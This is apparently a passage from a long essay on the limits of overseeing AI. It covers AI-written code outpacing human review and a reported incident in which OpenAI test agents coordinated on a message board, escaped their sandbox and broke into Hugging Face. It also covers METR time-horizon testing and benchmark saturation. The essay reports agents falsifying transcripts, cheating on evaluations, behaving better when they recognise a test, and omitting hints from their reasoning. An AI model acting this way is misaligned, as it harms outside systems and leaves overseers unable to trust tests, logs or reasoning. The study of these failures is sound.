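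The rates are assumptions, and ten seconds is not long enough to find out what an action was for. A company could have 150 people read a random 1 percent of actions. But if an agent did ten improper things in a day, there would be only about a 10 percent chance that a reviewer read any of them (1 − 0.99¹⁰), and the reviewer would still have to recognise it as improper. Using software to pick out the riskiest actions would help, but the reviewers would then depend on how the software rates risk.

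### What one company did with too much to read

Programmers are among the first people to have this problem at work. In many companies a programmer submits each change as a "pull request", and a colleague reads it before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they submitted within a year. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

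The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then AI had written about 90 percent of the requests, and the typical request had grown from 35 lines to 61. Total volume was 3.1 times what it had been in early 2025, but there were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as much to read.

The share of requests that at least one human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share that drew a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The median reviewer still commented on about three requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. These reviewers look a lot like Bainbridge's operator, who can no longer check the decisions and settles for asking whether they seem acceptable.

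Yet He and colleagues found no sign that the product suffered. The company did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These findings support the chess objection, but the measures are coarse and would miss security holes, service breakdowns and code that becomes hard to maintain. The company was also an unusually favourable case, because it was very enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on spending for it. The study does show fairly clearly that people read less of what the machines produce when there is more of it, even when reading it is their job.

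### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software, and the agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives these dates:

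| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared internal service |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices agents leaving messages and reaching the internet |
| 4–8 July | Heavy agent activity causes the service to fail; OpenAI rebuilds it, which also erases the messages, and resumes its tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
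| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and extend their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity with the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were involved |

OpenAI made the connection a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and ten weeks after the first note. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how the company found out, drawing on a talk it gave in August. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials, and learned that it was responsible when it heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

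The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own. Two of its staff and one person from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most never appeared on the board, and the surprises came in a cluster, as the discussion of independence suggests they would.

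### What the agents were after

In each task, an agent had to break into a piece of software through one particular weakness and bring back a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible, and the agents given those looked for ways to cheat. Within hours of setting up the board, they could work out the right flag for any task. Someone who knew they were aiming for a passing score might have expected them to hand in the flags and stop.

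The agents went on for days. A published paper about the test had led them to expect that the automatic scorer would also check how an agent obtained its flag, but OpenAI's version did not. According to METR, the attack on Hugging Face came out of a large joint effort to deceive this imaginary check, and its main purpose seems to have been to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the investigator from Redwood, calls this the most common motive in the agents' written reasoning. Other motives were to find solutions to particular tasks and to obtain shared equipment or credentials.

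Knowing a system's goal, then, isn't enough to predict what it will do. A chess program has a correct picture of the board, but these agents relied on a false assumption that nobody at OpenAI knew about. People could easily have guessed the agents' goal, but not from that alone how they would pursue it, and all their extra work gained them nothing.

The agents also influenced one another. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, and more than 90 percent of them quickly joined in. One agent acted as a coordinator and, while it was active, gave out roughly a tenth of all the assignments. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the others. OpenAI describes an agent that acknowledged in its reasoning text that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. It paused,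 and then another agent posted "GO" with a deadline of six minutes. An observer who had studied only the first agent, however carefully, could not have foreseen that message.

Accounts of the motive differ somewhat. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators, who reconstructed about 17,600 actions, believed the intruder was looking for test materials and solutions. OpenAI also says that finding solutions online was a primary motive, but adds that many agents carried on because of what they thought the scorer required. I give METR's account more weight than Hugging Face's because METR's investigators could read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. Its account still depends on the reasoning text being a fair guide to why the agents acted.

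### Six days with the records

The agents left a long record of messages and reasoning, without which the investigators could hardly have discovered the mistaken belief about the scorer. But the record consisted of about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Even if they averaged only a million tokens each, one person reading full-time would need around thirty years to read them all.

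So the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided free. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand. One missed a large amount of data, and the humans did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of records. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and one summarised an action without mentioning that it was plainly malicious. The agents doing the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model behind about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. METR says it could not rule out deception in the analysis, though it saw no specific case.

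In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, agents had also falsified the record so that it showed one command while the computer ran another. All the cases METR found were small, obvious trials, and it points out that better forgeries would have been harder to detect. METR concludes that it is less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. That admission seems to me more informative than any of the counts, because these specialists had unusual access and only one event to study, yet still had to rely on machines whose work they could not fully check.

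The outside investigation had other limits. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the outsiders to look only at 7 to 13 July, while its own 37-page report covered more. Their brief excluded OpenAI's safeguards and how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their text. METR took no payment, but acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in influenced some drafting decisions. It stands by its findings.

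### Whether anyone could have seen it coming

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, titled her personal account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She had much more relevant experience than most people, so her surprise is some evidence that the attack was hard to foresee.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, takes the opposite view. He sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him as calling the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety. Some facts support his view. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's own technical report, the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping from their test environments. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did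 not know about the message board, or did not see what it meant, although a team had noticed such messages in May. That was a failure of communication between people, which better tools for reading a model's activations would not have fixed.

Both views can be right, because they concern different predictions. After May, it was reasonable to expect agents that had already escaped their enclosures to escape again, and OpenAI could take precautions without a theory of their inner workings. It would have been far harder to predict that hundreds of them would attack this particular company to learn about a check that did not exist. The first kind of prediction is often enough to keep people safe, provided someone acts on it in time.

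Stopping an agent in time is also difficult. According to the complaint, which no court has yet tested, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and it had made 27 of those incidents public. OpenAI replied, according to CBS News, that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. One of the incidents happened on 20 September, after the company had strengthened its security. IBTimes UK reports an allegation that OpenAI detected an agent outside its enclosure within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

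## What tests and stated reasoning reveal, and how rapid progress weakens both

People who can neither read a model's weights nor keep up with its actions can still test it and read its reasoning. Measuring how often it succeeds at set tasks gives them some basis for predicting what it will manage elsewhere. Its reasoning appears in its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers or acts. METR's investigators relied on that text to explain the attack on Hugging Face. Neither method requires knowledge of features or circuits, but the results apply to one model, and companies now replace their models every few months.

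### How METR estimates a time horizon

The best-known measure of what agents can do is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50 percent. A model with a horizon of two hours does not itself work for two hours, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

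1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, most of which come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.
2. The model attempts each task six times, with tools, and a program scores the results.
3. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated.
4. METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success for a task of any length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

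One way to write the curve is P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ), where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1 and h is two hours, the model has a 50 percent chance of success on a two-hour task, 67 percent on a one-hour task and 20 percent on an eight-hour task. It reaches 80 percent only on tasks of half an hour or less, so anyone who needs the work done right four times out of five can rely on it only for tasks that short.

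Even then, the horizon is an average over very different tasks. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, when its horizon was a little over two hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Someone about to give GPT-5 a two-hour job would know from the horizon that success was possible, but not whether the job was one GPT-5 would always fail.

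The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and corrected or dropped some old ones. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed. The estimated doubling time for models released since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

Outside statisticians have found the trend more robust than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blogger's reanalysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long people took on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but accounting for people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, a possible bias that remains untested.

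Some doublings of an AI's time horizon can be harder than others, even when the doubling time is steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

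### Too few tasks that models fail

METR's method works only if the model fails often enough. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that easy tasks show the least a model can do, and hard ones set an upper limit on its ability. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

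Only 5 of the 228 tasks last 16 hours or more. On the curve above, with k still at 1, a model with a 20-hour horizon should succeed on about 2.8 of five 16-hour tasks, and a model with a 100-hour horizon on about 4.3. A fivefold difference in horizon thus changes the result by only one or two tasks, and a single broken task or lucky run could hide it. Somewhat shorter tasks help to separate the two models, but METR had timed people on just 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated how long the others take. In May 2026 it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

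A month later the suite failed in another way. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how to treat runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
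|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR did not regard any of these as a robust measurement. All three treatments can be defended, because cheating doesn't show whether a model could do the task properly, and finding the hidden answer takes some skill. Since its own test no longer produced a usable result, METR relied on scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models. That conclusion may well be right, but it means an independent tester had to depend partly on the company's own numbers.

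METR has since built a harder test suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) described the results in a post on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and some require judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

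The growth has continued on tasks with checkable answers. Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but if they are about right and the new suite gave reliable results for horizons of up to four working weeks, leading models would reach its limit after two doublings, or a little over seven months. METR would have to pay for a month's work to time even one person on a task of that length.

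### Benchmarks used up within months

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems. A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of its problems, so researchers can no longer use the scores to distinguish between those models. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard math problems from the research group Epoch AI, is an extreme example. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the problems. About 14 months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and then solved the last problem no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

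Epoch had meanwhile found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. It issued a corrected version in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. That version had been in use for about three months when GPT-6 Astra exhausted it. Checking a hard test takes time, as does timing people on long tasks, and by the time the errors are fixed, models may already be able to solve most of the problems.

Researchers can still write tests hard enough to measure the newest models. On *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a benchmark published in November that covers work such as chip design, law and biology, the best model scored 12 percent. But models are harder to compare over time, because somebody has to run the old ones on each new test, and often they can't. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models in January, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others.

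OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes perplexity as a measure that should last longer than benchmarks. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of text it has not seen, and lower is better. On OpenAI's main test data, its logarithm fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is now below 0.8. OpenAI has used much the same measure for years, while models had largely saturated the benchmarks of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era by GPT-4.

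But OpenAI adds that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Recent models turned out to be strong at cybersecurity and mathematics. Someone who had known the next model's exact perplexity could have predicted that it would be better, but not which abilities would improve. People worried about the model's effects mainly need to know which abilities those are.

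### Seven weeks at the top

Epoch also combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 held first place for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes, and no model since has led for as long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the leading model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median time in first place was about seven weeks.

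Seven weeks is short compared with the time that careful study takes:

- METR needs at least one to two weeks for a single time-horizon evaluation. By the summer of 2026 its public list still lacked figures for some prominent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.
- For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks. It called the evaluation preliminary, and it did not assess how well-behaved the model was.
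- An investigation of how Anthropic uses AI in its own research took METR 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so at least one of them was probably completed while METR was still at work.
- The study of Claude 3.5 Haiku's circuits came out about five months after the model.

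OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that its successor arrived on 17 November, 75 days later. An outside group that started an 11-week study on launch day would have finished two days after the successor came out.

A study of a model is still useful after a better model comes out, because people may go on using the older one for years. Models from the same company also have a lot in common, so what researchers learn about one will often hold for the next.

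The strength of the second reason depends on which properties carry over from one model to the next. A company's next model will almost certainly do better on mathematics than its last one, but its tendencies, such as how often it cheats, are less predictable. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a record rate, so anyone who had relied on its predecessors' figures would have been misled. Testers therefore have to measure tendencies again for each model, and tendencies are harder to measure than skills.

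### From the test to ordinary use

A test result is useful to the public only if it helps predict what a model does outside the test. METR's critics doubt that its results help much. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived, because a program can score all of them, none involves dealing with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. METR itself published that list of differences from real work. Witkin concludes that the graph is almost no help in judging whether AI will transform the economy. That seems too strong, since the measure has tracked large gains in programming, but his objection is a good one against reading a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours of an employee's job.

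In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates the gap between benchmark results and performance on real work. He uses data OpenAI and Google have published on how often their models succeed at real tasks inside the companies. He calculates that the models reach 80 percent success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates of that task length are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google.

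Part of this gap comes from how people measure task time. METR's professionals are new to a task, while a company researcher already knows the code and may need a tenth of the time. Naam's long horizons are also extrapolated from a general index of ability, and he adjusted OpenAI's figure himself. Some gap would probably remain after correcting for these differences. The remaining gap is reassuring in one respect, since the models are less capable at everyday work than the famous chart suggests.

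Tests can also make a model look weaker than it is. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, with the standard software around it and 99.9 percent with a version made for OpenAI's models. A failed test shows that a model could not do something with the tools it had. Relying on that failure is risky, because the same model may succeed with better tools.

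### Models that recognise a test

AI models may now behave better when they recognize that they are being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, and researchers can sometimes see it in a model's chain of thought, where the model writes that a situation looks artificial.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Over one experimental training run, the rate at which the model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. The researchers also trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or doing badly on purpose, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent.

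The researchers could not rule out that some of this large improvement came from models getting better at spotting tests. They had evidence that believing it is being tested makes a model less likely to act covertly.

Suppose a model never breaks rules when it suspects a test, but breaks them in 10 percent of other cases. If it suspects nothing in ordinary use, its rate there is 10 percent, but its rate in testing will be lower if it suspects some of the tests.

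| Share of tests the model recognises | Rule-breaking seen in tests | Rule-breaking in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8% | 10% |
| 20.6% | 7.9% | 10% |
| 90% | 1% | 10% |

The error is modest if the model recognises 20.6 percent of tests, but at 90 percent the testers would report a tenfold improvement that never happened. They could try to correct for this if they knew how often the model recognised a test, but they see only the cases in which it writes that it may be in one.

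Models that recognise a test do not always behave better in it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had identified their task as a test, and trying to satisfy the scorer made them behave much worse. Behaviour in a test is still partly a response to the test, so a clean result is weaker evidence for a model than for a bridge. Testers can make their tests more realistic, but a more capable model is also likely to detect smaller flaws in them, so a method that worked on last year's models may not work on the next ones. METR noted substantial test awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol.

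### Whether models mention the hints they use

Many of these problems would shrink if a model's reasoning text fully explained how it reached its answer. Testers could read why it did well and whether it suspected a test. In the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a team at Anthropic led by Yanda Chen and Joe Benton examined how complete the text is.

The team gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once plain and once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. The hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, or data in the prompt that contained the answer. If a model chose the hinted answer only when the hint was present, it had presumably used the hint. The researchers then checked whether its chain of thought mentioned this.

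Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of such cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. One hint claimed that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, which a supervisor would want to know about. Claude mentioned that hint 41 percent of the time and R1 19 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, and some of it made an elaborate case for the hinted answer.

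In a second experiment, the team trained models in settings where they could earn a reward by following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to do so in more than 99 percent of cases, but in most of the settings they mentioned the hint in their reasoning less than 2 percent of the time. Someone who read only the reasoning would usually have taken the wrong answers for honest mistakes.

These figures are for two models from early 2025, which companies have since replaced. The figures for a newer model such as GPT-6 Astra could be higher or lower. To find out, researchers have to repeat the experiment on each new model, and they need access to its raw reasoning, which companies do not always give to outsiders.

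### How a model adds, and how it describes adding

In a plainer case, researchers at Anthropic traced the circuits Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. They found two paths running side by side. One estimated that the sum was somewhere in the low nineties. The other worked out the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combined the two results to get the correct answer, 95.

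Then they asked Haiku how it had done the sum. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method children learn at school, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it.

Haiku learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but it learned to add by having its weights adjusted until its answers were right. Nothing in training forced its explanation to match its method, so it was probably not hiding anything. People do something similar when they give a neat reason for a choice they made on impulse, but most people have a fair idea of how other people's minds work and can discount the explanation. Readers of a model's explanation have little to check it against unless a team with the right tools has looked inside the model.

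A chain of thought differs from an explanation that a model gives afterwards. The model writes the chain of thought before its answer and reads that text as it continues. On a long calculation, it may be unable to reach the answer without writing down the intermediate results, in which case the text is part of the calculation.

### What the reasoning text still catches

This is the basis of the best reply to the hint experiments. A model can easily use a hint that names the answer without writing anything about it. In August 2025 METR ran similar experiments with clues that required reasoning to use, and found that models which used them nearly always showed this in their reasoning. Serious misbehaviour by an agent usually takes planning over many steps, so it is more like using a complicated clue than a simple hint.

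OpenAI found similar evidence during training. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, published in March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues used one model to monitor another that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The monitor caught about 95 percent of the cheating when it could read the chain of thought, but only about 60 percent when it saw just the actions. Monitoring the chain of thought is therefore well worth doing, though a lack of warnings doesn't prove that a model isn't cheating.

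The same study found that when the researchers penalised the model for reasoning that looked bad, it kept cheating but its reasoning revealed this less often. For this reason, METR praised OpenAI for not training GPT-5.6 Sol against its chain of thought. Sol's faults were fairly overt, and OpenAI's monitoring had found cases in which it tried to conceal misbehaviour. METR found this reassuring because it thought a company able to catch these faults would probably catch worse ones.

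Monitorability is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its chain of thought and its actions, and it can fall from one model to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model. That made the model harder to supervise by this method, about a year and a half after experiments had made the method look very promising. A monitor may still catch most of what it caught before. But METR was reassured about GPT-5.6 Sol partly because that model misbehaved so openly, and this reassurance does not automatically extend to a successor.

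METR had already pointed out that if later models show far fewer signs of misbehaviour, they may have become better behaved or may have learned to avoid detection. METR said that it would become more worried in that case, and that testers cannot settle the question in an ordinary evaluation before release because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

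## How people react to a machine described as acting on its own

Few people will ever read a model's chain of thought, and fewer still will compare it with the previous model's. If the difficulty of understanding AI frightens people, it does so through an impression, perhaps that the machine acts on its own or that nobody can predict what it will do next. Psychologists can create such impressions deliberately in a vignette experiment, where they randomly assign people different short descriptions and then ask everyone the same questions. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the descriptions must have caused the difference. This avoids the uncertainty about cause and effect that surveys leave.

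### Why autonomy or mystery might frighten people

The best-known theory of how laypeople judge risks comes from the psychologist Paul Slovic. *Perception of Risk*, his 1987 article, summarises studies in which he and his colleagues had people rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as newness and controllability. Two dimensions accounted for most of the pattern in the ratings. A hazard scores high on dread if people find it uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and forced on them. It scores high on the unknown dimension if it is new, its effects are invisible or delayed, and scientists do not yet understand it. Nuclear reactors scored high on both, while microwave ovens scored high only on the unknown dimension. Dread was the main predictor of how risky laypeople thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted it regulated.

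In Slovic's terms, a machine that nobody can stop falls under dread, and one that nobody can explain under the unknown. If AI follows the pattern of other hazards, its autonomy should alarm people more than its opacity does. That would fit with how passengers happily board aircraft they can't explain. But Slovic compared different hazards with one another, so it doesn't follow that people would become calmer about a particular hazard if it became easier to control.

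Integrated threat theory began as an explanation of prejudice between groups of people. It distinguishes realistic threats, to jobs, resources and safety, from symbolic threats, to a group's values and its sense of what makes it special. The theory extends to machines if people see them as a rival group. Gray, Yam and colleagues, in *The Psychology of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, use the same distinction for reactions to being replaced by machines. Symbolic threats can sound far-fetched, but Ferrari and colleagues describe a Japanese study in which 900 people watched videos of humanlike robots in everyday situations and commented freely. Many were afraid that the robots would damage human relationships and human identity. (They also feared that somebody would use the robots for evil, which is a fear of people.)

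Autonomy matters in this theory because a machine that decides for itself can do more jobs, and because people tend to regard deciding for oneself as a human privilege. Understanding the machine makes no difference. An accountant who could follow every step of the program that replaced her would still have lost her job, and possibly her sense that the work required a human.

A third theory starts from people's need to predict and control their surroundings. It is the only one of the three in which the main problem is not understanding the machine. Adam Waytz and colleagues tested a version of it in *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (2010) and found that people were more likely to see a mind in a device when it seemed unpredictable, and when they had more to gain from predicting it. Most people have had a computer crash at the worst moment and felt it was doing so on purpose. The explanation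 is that everyone has long practice in predicting what other people will do from their wishes and beliefs, so they try to predict the device by treating it as a person.

Seeing a mind in a machine could increase fear or reduce it. A machine with a mind may have its own plans, which sounds threatening. But in the last of their studies, Waytz and colleagues found that people who thought of something as humanlike also found it more understandable and predictable. Seeing a mind in the machine may therefore relieve the unease that unpredictability causes. The experiments measured how much of a mind people saw in the machine, so they can't show which effect is stronger.

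### An assistant called Corion

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments on autonomy and threat. Stories about AI usually combine autonomy with sentience, the capacity to sense and feel. For example, a robot that rebels against its masters also resents them. The experiments examined how people react to each quality without the other.

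The research began with three pilot studies of 374 American adults in total. In the first, 124 people wrote down what "autonomy" and "sentience" meant to them. They associated autonomy with independence, freedom, decision-making and control, and sentience with feeling, thinking and awareness. In the second, 100 people ranked the abilities that belong to each. The third tested the descriptions on 150 people.

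The main experiments had 2,702 participants, all American adults recruited online. They read about Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. In Experiment 1, one group read that Corion "can turn themselves on at any time" and acts completely independently of others. When a breeze cooled the room, Corion switched on, dropped its calculations and decided to read about wind and heat instead. The other group read that Corion can never turn itself on. In their version, Corion was off when the breeze came and stayed off until someone needed a calculation.

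Everyone then read the same account of Corion's working day, in which the boss blames it for a mistake and makes it work overtime. Afterwards they rated Corion's autonomy, sentience and mind, and answered questions about AI in general. Three of these were about harm, such as whether robots and AIs may harm future generations, so they measured perceived threat rather than fear. Another three were about support for bans on advanced AI.

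The description greatly changed how autonomous Corion seemed to the 254 people in Experiment 1. The average rating was 11.6 out of 100 in one group and 74.7 in the other. Perceived harm rose by only about half a point on a seven-point scale, an effect size of d = 0.28, and support for bans did not change measurably.

Suppose the answers follow a bell curve and we pick one person at random from each group. The person who read about the autonomous Corion would give it the higher autonomy rating about 99 times in 100. That person would see more harm in AI than the other person only 58 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

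A small effect is not surprising, because half a page about one invented assistant is unlikely to change someone's opinion of AI as a whole very much. People who already think of AI as something that acts by itself would also learn little from the text. Corion is about as harmless as an autonomous machine could be, since it used its freedom to read about the wind, unlike the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Because the story isn't frightening, any increase in perceived harm comes from autonomy itself, but the experiment shows little about how people would react to a machine that used its autonomy badly.

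### Autonomy compared with sentience

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 256 other people, but this time the Corion was described as either having feelings or having none. The one with feelings enjoyed the breeze and stayed mildly content long afterwards. Describing the Corion as sentient raised perceived harm by d = 0.32, slightly more than describing it as autonomous had. This time support for bans also rose, by d = 0.30.

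One possible reason is that people who read about Corion's feelings also inferred that it was independent. The sentience text raised Corion's autonomy rating by about 37 points, although it contained nothing about Corion acting alone. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that sentience may have seemed threatening because it brought autonomy to mind. The sizes of the effects do not fit this explanation perfectly. The autonomy text raised the autonomy rating by 63 points, so if only perceived autonomy mattered, the sentience text should have raised perceived harm by a little over half as much as the autonomy text did. It raised perceived harm by at least as much, but the margins of error are too wide to tell whether perceived autonomy explains the whole effect.

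To separate autonomy from sentience, Experiments 3 and 4 each split participants into four roughly equal groups, which read about a Corion with both qualities, only autonomy, only sentience, or neither. Experiment 3 named the two qualities explicitly. Experiment 4, which had about twice as many participants, left out the names in case they clashed with people's existing ideas.

| Experiment | People | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm (d) | Effect of sentience on perceived harm (d) | Support for bans |
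|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28 | Not varied | No clear change |
| 2 | 256 | Not varied | 0.32 | Up 0.30 with sentience |
| 3 | 741 | 0.24 | Below 0.1, not significant | Down 0.15 with sentience |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.11 | Below 0.1, not significant | No clear change |

Pauketat and colleagues report F statistics for Experiments 3 and 4. The table's d values for these experiments come from the approximation d ≈ 2√(F/N), where N is the number of people. In Experiment 4, for example, F for autonomy was 4.10 and N was 1,451, so d is about 2√(4.10/1,451), or 0.11.

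Autonomy raised perceived harm every time, while sentience did so only when people read about it alone, so Pauketat and colleagues conclude that autonomy increases perceived threat more than sentience does. Their meta-analysis, which pooled all four experiments, found a larger average effect for sentience (0.90) than for autonomy (0.70). That result does not bear on their conclusion about threat because it combines seven outcomes, including how much mind people saw in Corion and how well they thought people should treat AI.

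The average of the harm results alone, weighted by the number of people, is about 0.16 for autonomy and below 0.08 for sentience, whichever direction the two non-significant effects took. So autonomy probably does threaten people more, but the difference could be as small as 0.09, which chance could produce. It does not follow that the two effects differ just because one is significant and the other is not.

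The effect of autonomy is also smallest in the largest experiment, where it only just reached significance (p = 0.043) and no two of the four Corions differed significantly in perceived harm. Still, all three experiments point the same way, and the researchers registered their predictions beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out a lucky result. But the effect would have to be much larger for autonomy alone to explain widespread fear of AI.

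People who saw more harm in AI were more likely to support bans, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. Yet the autonomy text, which raised perceived harm, never raised support for bans. The increase in perceived harm may have been too small to affect support, or people's views on bans may come from somewhere else, such as politics, and may not change after reading about one assistant. Describing AI as sentient raised support for bans in one experiment, lowered it in the next and made no difference in the last. Pauketat and colleagues mention two possible reasons, the change in the news after ChatGPT's release and the explicit labels.

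### Robots that can disregard an order

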